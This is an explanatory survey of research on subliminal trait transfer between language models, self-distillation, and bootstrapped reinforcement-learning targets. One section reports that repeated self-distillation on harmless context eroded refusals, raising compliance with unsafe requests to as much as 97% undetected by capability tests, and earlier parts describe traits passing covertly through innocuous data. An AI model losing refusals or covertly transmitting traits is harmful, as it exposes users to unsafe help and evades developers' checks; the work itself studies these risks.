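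Transfer can occur between models that don't share starting weights, but it is weak. Between the two families, 774 students beat every control, and chance would rarely produce more than 229. Shared starting weights clearly strengthened the effect in Pythia but not in OLMo. In OLMo, the median increase was 2.1 points for models that shared only their starting weights and 3.4 points for models that shared only their training text. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so ordinary distillation may produce less transfer.

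The one-step theorem can't explain transfer between models with different starting weights, so part of the signal must come from something else. Some of it comes from how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The new sequences preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so how much number frequencies matter seems to depend on the model.

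According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), one group found that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly prevented the transfer. Another group found that the student learns to add a nearly constant vector to its internal activations, similar to the change that a system prompt describing the trait would cause. The paper's own method identifies acquired traits from the change in the student's weights, without the training data.

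The transfer sometimes extends beyond one trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers with a favourite colour also made students more likely to choose related colours, and the students separated the colours more clearly as training went on. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences also pass between models that process both images and text, and that the effect grows with more teacher-generated data.

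Tang and colleagues also found that passing on a preference and acquiring one are partly separate abilities. They used saved versions of the same model from different points in its original training, and trained students on the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of numbers. Teachers from step 2,000 could influence students from step 8,000 or later. When the later models were the teachers, they had almost no effect on students from step 2,000, even though their preferences were stronger. A failed transfer between two models doesn't show that the teacher's data are harmless, because another student might acquire the trait.

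## Self-distillation in language models

In subliminal learning, the teacher passes on a trait it acquired earlier. In the self-distillation methods that spread in 2026, teacher and student are the same language model, but the teacher also receives privileged context, such as a worked solution or an error message. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions without this context. Unlike retraining a model on its own predictions alone, this can in principle add information the model lacked.

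### One model in two roles

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the student sees a problem $x$ and writes an answer $y$. The teacher reads the same answer with the context $c$ added to the problem. At each position $t$, it gives its own probabilities for the next token. On-policy training minimises

$$L_{\text{on}}=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\bar p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big),$$

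where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The bar means that the gradient treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore $c$.

For example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, then adds that $n$ should be left out. The student generated its answer before receiving this feedback. Suppose that where the code sets the upper limit, the student gave a probability of 0.6 to a token that includes $n$ and 0.4 to one that excludes it. The teacher is given the feedback and assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. This position adds $0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9}=0.75$ to the loss, while positions where both assign the same probabilities add nothing.

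In off-policy training, the teacher writes the answer with $c$ in view, and the student learns to predict it:

$$L_{\text{off}}=\mathbb E_{y\sim \bar p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

The teacher's answers rarely contain the student's typical mistakes, so the student gets little training in how to continue after one. On-policy training avoids this problem by using text that the student generated.

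### Gains in efficiency and retention

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning with a policy gradient, which raises the probability of answers that earn a reward. A popular version, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight programs pass their tests, every token in those two gets a weight of $+0.75$ and every token in the other six gets $-0.25$. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Self-distillation instead gives each possible token its own weight, $\ln(\text{teacher's probability}/\text{student's probability})$. In the earlier example, these weights are $-1.79$ and $+0.81$.

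*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) applied this idea to programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The teacher's context included error messages and, where available, one of the student's successful attempts. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% with GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and tool use, where the teacher's only added context was a successful attempt, self-distillation averaged 70.2% across two models, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. The self-distilled models' answers were also less than a third as long, on average, as those of the GRPO-trained models.

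Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used expert demonstrations as the context. When they trained one model on three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier skills while learning new ones with self-distillation, but quickly lost them with ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations. They also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly and 98% of indirect ones, compared with 80% of each after fine-tuning on question-answer pairs. The original model had answered none, so in this case the information must have come from the training material.

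Both groups found larger benefits in larger models, which make better use of context. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on science questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion. It also took about four times as long to train. The theoretical analysis in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds little difference between the two methods on a single task, so the main advantage of self-distillation should be in retaining earlier skills.

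### New problems and new subjects

The coding result has an important weakness. Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 problems with half of each problem's test cases, then evaluated the model on the same problems with all the test cases. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026), but kept half of the problems out of training. The table gives changes in accuracy after 200 steps, in percentage points.

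| Model | Self-distillation: training problems, same tests | Self-distillation: training problems, held-out tests | Self-distillation: new problems | GRPO: new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Most of the gain carried over to held-out tests of the same problems, so the models had not simply learned to pass particular tests. A program that passes some tests for a problem usually passes the others too. But none of the gain carried over to new problems. The self-distilled models also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each training problem than the GRPO models did, which suggests they had memorised solutions. Even on the training problems, GRPO overtook self-distillation in both Qwen models after about 160 steps, twice the length of the original comparison.

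Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one subject and tested it on others. Self-distillation and GRPO reached similar average accuracy on the training subjects, at 66.1% and 67.0%. But after training on biology, chemistry, materials science or physics, the self-distilled models lost between 7.1 and 16.6 points on the other subjects and tool use, while the GRPO models gained about one point. After training on tool use, by contrast, self-distillation gained 0.9 points and GRPO lost 2.1.

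These results undermine the claim that self-distillation generalises better than reinforcement learning. They are less relevant to Shenfeld and colleagues' work, which compared self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning and used demonstrations instead of the model's own successful answers.

### Does the update point towards higher reward?

Shenfeld and colleagues justify their method by assuming that the teacher approximates an ideal one. If $R$ is the reward for an answer and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high rewards, the ideal teacher is

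$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \ln\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}=\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}-\ln Z,$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight on each answer is then its reward, apart from a scale factor and a constant that cancels on average. Learning from this teacher would therefore move the weights in the same direction as a policy gradient.

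Adhinarta and colleagues compared the first updates from GRPO and self-distillation with the policy gradient on new coding problems, the direction in which a small step improves accuracy most. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity was $+0.121$ for GRPO and $-0.167$ for self-distillation, so a small self-distillation step should reduce accuracy. The figures were $+0.422$ and $+0.062$ for Olmo-3-7B, and $+0.070$ and $+0.013$ for Qwen3-14B, though the last was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The self-distillation gradients were nearly identical from run to run, so random variation doesn't explain their poor alignment, and the real teacher evidently differs from the ideal one.

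### Losing the habit of doubt

One difference is that a teacher model that has seen the solution has little uncertainty to express. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a reasoning model 100 maths problems with different amounts of help and counted its uses of ten words that often signal doubt or a change of direction, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively".

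| Context | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. When the model had written these answers without help, its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition, changed little, from 54.8% to 51.0%. When it had written them with access to the full solution, its score fell to 20.2%. On-policy self-distillation with full solutions also reduced the score, by about 40%.

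A student can learn the teacher's confidence without learning the solutions. For example, suppose the student can't distinguish two kinds of problem, one needing method A and the other method B. It starts with probabilities of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for "wait". The teacher, which sees the solution, gives the right method 0.93, the wrong one 0.05 and "wait" 0.02. If both kinds are equally common and the student minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\|\text{student})$, it learns the average: 0.49 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.02 for "wait". The student is no better at choosing between the methods, but its probability of pausing to reconsider has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02.

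Other experiments support the idea that losing these expressions does harm. When Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during GRPO training, answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) used no privileged solution. It trained five models on their own correct answers, written under an instruction not to express doubt. All five did worse on the 2024 AIME, and the strongest fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that fuller context reduced the number of points where a thinking model's answer could branch, but had little effect on a model that answers more directly.

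Kim and colleagues argue that doubt is less useful when the training and test problems are similar. The chemistry questions on which self-distillation had done well came from only six problem types, whereas their own maths set had about 14,000 different problems. This may explain why short, confident answers looked like an improvement in the earlier experiments. GRPO's long answers contained some pointless repetition, but the difficulty is removing it without also removing useful checks.

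### Gains from an existing thinking mode

Other experiments reported large gains in mathematics, but many of these seem to come from an ability the model already had. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Zhao and colleagues had turned it on for the teacher and off for the student, so the teacher had both the solution and the thinking mode to help it. Adhinarta and colleagues varied these two advantages separately. The table gives the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter student on three maths competitions with thinking off. Before training, it scored 19.3%.

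| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Teacher with thinking on | Teacher with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| Solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The teacher's thinking mode made a large difference, but providing the correct solution worked no better than providing an irrelevant one, and worse than providing none. Some students wrote the marker that closes a thinking block, although thinking was off. These gains also show that the gradient test is a poor guide to the result of longer training. In the Qwen models, every version of this training initially pointed away from the policy gradient on new maths problems, including the version that more than doubled the student's accuracy.

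Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, call this effect "reasoning arbitrage". On problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed in 12 attempts, giving the teacher the solution raised its accuracy from 0% to 58.6%. The solution also helped the teacher recover after a student's error. But across three model sizes, teachers with the solution identified only 13% to 25.5% of partial answers that contained an error. Evidently, a teacher that can finish a problem correctly may still be unable to tell where an answer went wrong, which is the ability on-policy training needs.

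The thinking mode may not explain every gain. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) found large improvements even with the teacher's thinking off. The student's average on four maths benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.5% when the teacher was given correct solutions, and to 67.6% when it was given solutions to other problems. The gains in the right-hand column above were negligible, but the two experiments differed in their training data and several settings. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) suggests that any worked solution may change the teacher's style, notation or sense of when to stop, even if it contains nothing about the current problem. Shrestha and Tessier trained each version only once, and they caution that even if a student's predictions move towards the thinking mode, that may not be why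 it improved.

### What the teacher should see

The content of the context can still matter. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), replacing a relevant solution or list of key points with one from another problem lowered a small model's score by about two points, though each comparison used a single run. Qiu and Agarwal also tested a purified method that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that depends only on the solution. The teacher and student both had thinking on, so without the solution they would have been identical and the student would not have changed. After 100 steps, three models were 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting accuracy with the purified method and 1.9 to 3.6 points below it with the standard method.

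Giving the teacher more detailed context doesn't always work better. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a full solution with four shorter contexts: the name of a strategy, a general way to frame the problem, the problem's category, and the final answer alone. The best of the first three beat the full solution by 1.4 points in a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points in an 8-billion-parameter one, but the full solution was best in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Full solutions changed the teacher's predictions the most at every model size, so the size of this change is a poor measure of how useful a context is.

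*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, concludes that hints, plans and comments on specific errors transfer best and that the bare answer transfers worst. Tian and colleagues' results support the claim about the bare answer less well, because it did about as well as the full solution in their two larger models. More generally, the review concludes that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it later. That fits the experiment on natural disasters, since a model can store a fact and recall it for many questions, but the solution to one maths problem may help little with the next.

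For code, Hübotter and colleagues found that error messages and a successful attempt together gave 48.3% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for the attempt alone and 39.9% for the messages alone. Adding the student's failed attempt to the context reduced accuracy to 44.5%, because it made the teacher too likely to repeat the same approach. These figures come from the evaluation that reused the training problems, so the ranking may not hold for new problems.

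### Repeated rounds and the erosion of refusals

If the teacher is updated along with the student, a small change in one round can grow in the next. In Hübotter and colleagues' coding experiments, a teacher updated slowly to match the student did slightly better than a frozen one, but updating it immediately made training unstable. On maths, Kim and colleagues found that even slow updates made answers shorter and less accurate, because each teacher was more confident than the last and the student became less and less uncertain.

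Refusals of unsafe requests can erode in a similar way. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained two 14-billion-parameter models on their own answers, which were safe at first, while the teacher saw harmless context. The models originally complied with 26% and 31% of the 440 unsafe requests in a benchmark. After off-policy training, they complied with as many as 94% and 97%. On-policy training had a smaller effect, but compliance still reached 73% in one case. The models did as well as before on maths and following instructions, so tests of ordinary ability would not have revealed the problem.

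Compliance increased more in larger models. Across six sizes of Qwen3, it fell slightly in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to context, which is also the proposed reason self-distillation teaches them more effectively.

They think the harmless context slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens, which largely determine whether the model refuses, and that repeated training amplifies this shift. For example, if each round of training multiplied the odds of a refusal by 0.6, a model that refused 99% of the time would still refuse 98% of the time after one round, but only 37% after ten. In line with this explanation, the trained models differed from the originals mostly in the first few tokens, and the difference grew during training. Unlike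 in subliminal learning, the first teacher did not already have the unwanted trait.

The cause is still a hypothesis, and the experiments cover only two model families. The reported figures come from the points in training where the effect was strongest, excluding models whose answers had become nonsensical. Preliminary tests with randomly chosen harmless requests did not show the effect, so it may be uncommon in ordinary training. But a single round may change refusals very little, so developers who repeat self-distillation would need to test refusals throughout training, even when every answer and piece of context looks safe.

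## Learning from bootstrapped targets

Many reinforcement-learning systems build their targets partly from the network's own current predictions, a practice called bootstrapping. This is similar to self-distillation at every training step. Rewards add new information to the targets, but the targets also change as the network learns.

### Temporal-difference learning

An agent, such as a program that plays a video game, passes through a series of states and collects rewards. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

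$$V(s)=\mathbb E\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2r_3+\dots\big],$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. To train a network $v_\theta$ to predict this value, one can wait for the game to end and use the rewards the agent actually received, which is called the Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead uses the reward $r$ from a single step and the network's own estimate for the next state $s'$:

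$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma v_\theta(s')-v_\theta(s)\big]\,\nabla v_\theta(s).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the bracketed term is the TD error. The update treats the target $r+\gamma v_\theta(s')$ as a constant, although it depends on $\theta$.

Suppose a state always leads back to itself with reward 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. Its true value is 10. If the estimate starts at 0 and each round fits the current target exactly, the estimates are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. The error shrinks by 10% per round, and the estimate reaches about 9 after 22 rounds.

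Intermediate methods add up $n$ real rewards before using the network's estimate. Chen and Maguluri (2026) note in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* that bootstrapping works well in practice, but that theorists still can't say how efficient it is.

### Divergence with a single weight

In a classic example, state A leads to state B with reward 0. The network has one weight, $w$, and estimates the value of A as $w$ and the value of B as $2w$. If training updates the network only at A, each step gives

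$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha(2\gamma w-w)=\big[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\big]\,w.$$

For any $\gamma$ above 0.5, the factor is greater than 1 and $w$ grows without limit. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $w=1$, the target for A is 1.98. One step raises $w$ to 1.098, which is closer to that target, but it also raises the estimate for B, so the new target is 2.17 and the TD error grows from 0.98 to 1.08. After 50 updates, $w$ is about 107.

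If all rewards are 0, the true value of both states is 0, which the network represents exactly at $w=0$. This function has the smallest possible norm, yet training moves away from it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls this solution a "repelling equilibrium". With fixed labels, small enough gradient steps lower the training loss, but bootstrapping methods typically have no fixed loss to lower. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, identifies this as the root cause of divergence.

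Training at B can prevent the problem. Suppose B leads back to itself with reward 0. An update there multiplies $w$ by $1-4\alpha(1-\gamma)$, so if the learning rate is small and B gets $m$ updates for each update at A, $w$ shrinks when

$$4m(1-\gamma)>2\gamma-1.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$, this takes at least 25 updates at B for each one at A. An agent that trained on states as often as it visited them would easily meet this condition, because it would never leave B. This is called on-policy training, and TD learning with fixed features converges under it. Off-policy training uses states in other proportions, for example from recordings of a different agent. The combination of off-policy data, bootstrapping and estimates that share weights is called the "deadly triad".

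### Larger networks

Deep networks often combine all three without diverging. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues first added one trainable number $u$ to the two-state example, so that the estimates became $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. They updated both states equally often. The original example diverges under these updates when $\gamma$ is large, but in the modified version the estimates grew and then returned to zero.

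They then trained deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each possible action, on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings. No true value could exceed 100, because rewards were at most 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99. Estimates often rose above a million before falling back below 100, but they never became infinite.

With the basic method, value estimates exceeded 100 at some point in 61% of runs. Runs were much more stable when they computed targets with a target network, a copy of the main network that is updated only occasionally. Using more real rewards before bootstrapping also helped. Larger networks exceeded the limit more often than small ones, contrary to what van Hasselt and colleagues had expected. Target networks don't remove the underlying problem. In the original two-state example, $w$ still grows by a factor of $2\gamma$ per copy if it fully fits the frozen target before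 each new copy.

### Loss of feature rank

Even when the estimates stay finite, bootstrapping can change the features a network learns. In 2020, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recorded the outputs of the last hidden layer for a batch of states and actions. They arranged these features in a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ and defined its effective rank as the smallest $k$ for which

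$$\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_k}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_d}\ge0.99.$$

If the singular values are 10, 5, 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the top three make up 99.1% of the total, so the effective rank is 3.

In agents trained on recorded Atari games, the effective rank fell to between 20 and 100, although the layer had 512 units. Performance usually fell with it. The rank also collapsed with four times as much data, and in a simple grid world it collapsed even when the network restarted from new random weights in every round. It did not collapse when the targets were Monte Carlo returns, which is good evidence that bootstrapping caused the collapse.

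One of the group's explanations extends the theory of self-distillation in regression, where a fit with penalty $c$ keeps a fraction $d/(c+d)$ of a pattern with eigenvalue $d$. Bootstrapping does the same, but it discounts the result and adds the rewards again before the next fit. Suppose every state leads back to itself, $\gamma=0.9$, and the rewards contain one unit each of a strong pattern ($d=1$) and a weak one ($d=0.1$). The true values then contain 10 units of each. With $c=0.1$, the estimates are:

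| Rounds | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.26 | 0.83 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 0.91 | 4.8 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 0.91 | 5.5 |

The rewards keep the estimates from shrinking to zero, which can happen in repeated self-distillation, but the weak pattern falls further and further behind the strong one.

A kernel model has fixed features, so this calculation can't show how features lose rank. To study that, Kumar and colleagues analysed deep linear networks, where large singular values grow faster than small ones. They argued that the resulting loss of rank compounds with each round when the new targets are close to the previous estimates. This argument is less secure than the experiments because it replaces gradient descent's preference for low rank with an explicit penalty.

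Kumar and colleagues also tried penalizing the gap between the largest and smallest squared singular values of the features. With recorded data, the penalty improved a standard deep Q-network on all 16 games tested, by a median of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, it improved the more elaborate Rainbow agent by a median of 20.6% but made the standard one 11.5% worse. They concluded that the penalty treats a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

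### Loss of plasticity

Low rank matters partly because an agent's targets keep changing. Plasticity is a trained network's remaining ability to fit new targets. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney measured it directly in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained saved copies of Atari agents, taken from different points in training, for 50,000 steps each to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network. Copies from later in training had modestly higher errors in most games.

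Targets that change can have this effect even without bootstrapping. The same group trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits, with a new set of random targets in each of 30 rounds. Small networks became steadily worse at fitting new targets, while networks with about a million weights became better.

Two networks can compute the same function but differ greatly in plasticity. A network that outputs zero because its last layer's weights are zero can change its output in a few gradient steps, but if all its ReLU units are inactive on every input, those units get no gradient and cannot recover. An agent that rarely receives a reward spends much of its training fitting targets near zero, so it could drift towards this inactive state. Lyle and colleagues saw signs of this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very few rewards, where some agents' features collapsed. Their measure counts only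 singular values above a fixed threshold, so it falls when all the features shrink together, which the 99% rule would not detect.

Researchers have proposed many other causes. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, list dormant units, units that have become almost linear, sharp minima and a degenerate tangent kernel. In the kernel picture, a network whose kernel has only a few large eigenvalues can change its outputs quickly in only a few patterns. Very large targets can also damage plasticity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms that cause plasticity loss and offers a remedy for one, weakening gradients. However, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write that many measures correlate with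 plasticity loss but its causes have not been clearly identified. In their experiments, the amount of randomness in the agent's actions had a significant effect.

### Rank collapse and growing values

Recent evidence suggests that low rank is less harmful than it first appeared. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control simulated robots. Their value networks, called critics, had 2,048 units per hidden layer and no normalisation. Most runs made 2 to 16 gradient updates per step of experience. An automatic guard stopped any run whose loss or value estimates exploded.

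On HalfCheetah, a running task, with 16 updates per step, the critics lost rank and more than three quarters of their units became dormant, but the agents kept improving up to step 60,000 and the guard stopped none of them. On Walker2d, with four updates per step, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs within 80,000 steps. The growth rate of the value estimates up to step 15,000 helped predict which runs it would stop. In a random pair of one stopped and one surviving run, the stopped run had the faster early growth 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on another task, Ant. The share of dormant units predicted no better than chance.

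The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its evidence. The drop in rank after learning had begun predicted failure about as well as the growth in values did, so only the initial drop and the dormant units look harmless. Resetting the critics on HalfCheetah also improved the final result in all six paired comparisons, which suggests that the collapse did some harm. The guard ended any run whose loss exploded, so it is unknown whether those runs would have recovered, as many of the Atari agents did. With standard networks of 256 units and smaller batches, the guard stopped none of 24 Walker2d runs, even at 16 updates per step.

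### Useful features from inaccurate targets

Bootstrapped targets can also teach a network good features before the targets are accurate. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a specially constructed family of problems. Each episode has $H$ stages, with a reward only at the last. The best action at each stage depends on a hidden quadratic function of the $d$ inputs. A two-layer ReLU network estimates the values, and the target network is updated after every gradient step.

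The last stage learns from the reward, and each earlier stage learns from the estimates for the stage after it. The target assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest estimate, so even a rough estimate of which action is better gives some states higher estimated values than others. These differences help the previous stage learn its own hidden function. If the agent always acted at random, every earlier state would have the same value and the earlier stages would have nothing to learn.

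Li and colleagues also compared an ordinary first update with one that changed only the output layer. For $d$ inputs, also changing the hidden layer made the response to the quadratic signal $2(d+1)$ times as large, or 22 times as large for ten inputs. After enough updates, the estimates approach the true values, apart from a constant at each stage and errors from limited data and network width.

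The mechanism behind the two-state example can't operate in this construction, because each stage has its own weights and updating one stage can't change the estimates at the next. The effect of the agent's choice on the true value also becomes at least 96 times weaker with each stage further from the reward. The theorem shows that networks can learn features without accurate targets, but it has little bearing on the stability of networks that share weights between states.

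### Predicting a slowly updated copy

Bootstrapping can work without rewards. In self-supervised methods such as BYOL, a network receives an altered version of an image, such as a cropped or recoloured one, and predicts the output that a slowly updated copy of itself gives for another version of the same image. The copy starts with random weights, but learning to predict even a random network's outputs can improve a network's features. However, the network could learn to give the same output for every image, which would make its predictions perfect but its features useless.

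A linear model with two weights shows how training can avoid this. Take one direction in the images, with variance 1, and let $s$ be the covariance between two altered versions $x$ and $x'$ of the same image. The network outputs $wx$, the copy outputs $\bar wx'$, and an extra weight $p$, called the predictor, turns the network's output into a guess $pwx$. With squared error, and a copy that keeps up with the network but counts as a constant in the gradient, training gives

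$$\frac{dw}{dt}=p\,w\,(s-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=w^2(s-p).$$

Without a predictor, $p$ is fixed at 1 and $w$ shrinks to zero as $e^{-(1-s)t}$. A slower copy only delays the collapse. With a trainable predictor, $p$ moves to $s$ and $w$ then stops changing. Since $w^2-p^2$ stays constant, a network that starts with $p=0$ and $w=0.1$ ends with $w=\sqrt{0.01+s^2}$. This is 0.91 for a direction with $s=0.9$ and 0.14 for one with $s=0.1$.

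The model therefore favours features that the alterations leave intact. If the alterations change colours but preserve shapes, it learns mostly about shape. Weight decay strengthens this bias. With decay strength $\lambda$ on both weights, a direction can persist only if $s>2\sqrt\lambda$. For $\lambda=0.01$, the direction with $s=0.9$ can still settle at $w=0.89$, but the one with $s=0.1$ disappears.

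The copy must be treated as a constant here, because if the gradient also adjusted it to make it easier to predict, $w$ would shrink to zero even with a predictor. The opposite holds in the two-state example, where treating the target as a constant lets $w$ grow without limit and a gradient through both estimates would take it to the correct value of zero. Real networks are non-linear and learn many directions at once, so this model illustrates how a predictor can prevent collapse but doesn't prove that it always will.

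### Resets, normalisation and regularisation towards the start

The simplest way to restore plasticity is to periodically give the network new random weights and retrain it on the agent's stored experience. Bordne and Biedenkapp did this every 200,000 steps in runs of a million steps, on three simulated control tasks with noisy observations or actions. Resets improved results on the two harder tasks, and the relative advantage of resetting grew as the observations became noisier. But at the highest noise level on one of these tasks, every method performed about the same. In the most difficult settings, unstable value estimates were a bigger problem than gradual plasticity loss.

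Layer normalisation can limit how fast value estimates grow. Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of Walker2d agents matched by random seed, with layer normalisation in one agent of each pair. The guard stopped 17 of the runs without normalisation and none of the runs with it. But in the 15 pairs where the guard stopped neither run, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without it. Combining remedies doesn't necessarily help. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that resets alone did better than resets with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise, but worse when the noise was in the actions.

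A third approach keeps part of the network close to its starting point. Lyle and colleagues added $k$ extra outputs $g_i$ to the last hidden layer and penalised them for moving away from a scaled copy of their starting values:

$$\mathbb E_x\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(g_i(x;\theta)-\beta\,g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2.$$

The weights can change as long as the features can still produce these outputs. With ten extra outputs and $\beta=100$, the penalty improved Rainbow's average performance over 57 Atari games. The largest gains came in games that Rainbow had played worse than people do. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a simpler agent never scored without the penalty, but with it the agent overtook the unmodified Rainbow late in training.

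The penalty slowed learning in some other games, including *Asteroids*. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed this slowdown, apparently because the network then had enough room to preserve its starting features while learning new ones. Simply adding the features of a fixed random network didn't help, so the benefit seems to come from how the penalty changes learning throughout the network rather than from the random features themselves.

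## Preferences acquired from earlier training

Resetting a network helps when earlier training has left it less able to learn. More often, engineers keep the trained weights because they make the next task easier. Language models, for example, are trained in several stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. The earlier task then partly replaces the random starting weights as an influence on what the network learns next.

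### A head start or a different function

In the kernel regime, training selects the interpolating function closest to the starting function, as measured by the kernel at the starting weights. Earlier training changes both the starting function and the kernel, so it can change how fast a network learns the next task and which function it learns.

The linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ shows how earlier training can affect what a model learns later. Suppose each input is +1 or −1, the two inputs are always equal in the training data, and the label is their shared value. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount until they add up to 1. A model that starts at $(0,0)$ ends at $(0.5,\,0.5)$. A model that has already learned to rely on the first input might start at $(0.8,\,0)$ and end at $(0.9,\,0.1)$. Both fit the training data perfectly, so longer training wouldn't change them,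 but on the new input $(1,-1)$ the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.8.

If the data also include examples where the inputs disagree, only one pair of weights fits, and both models reach it. Earlier training then affects only how quickly they get there. The first model starts at a distance of 1 from the right weights whether the label equals $x_1$ or $x_2$. The second starts at a distance of 0.2 if the label equals $x_1$, but 1.28 if it equals $x_2$, so its earlier training speeds up learning in the first case and slows it down in the second.

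Most experiments on real networks compare losses after a fixed amount of training, which can't separate the two effects. Comparing networks that have reached the same loss gives stronger evidence that the function has changed.

### Brackets before English

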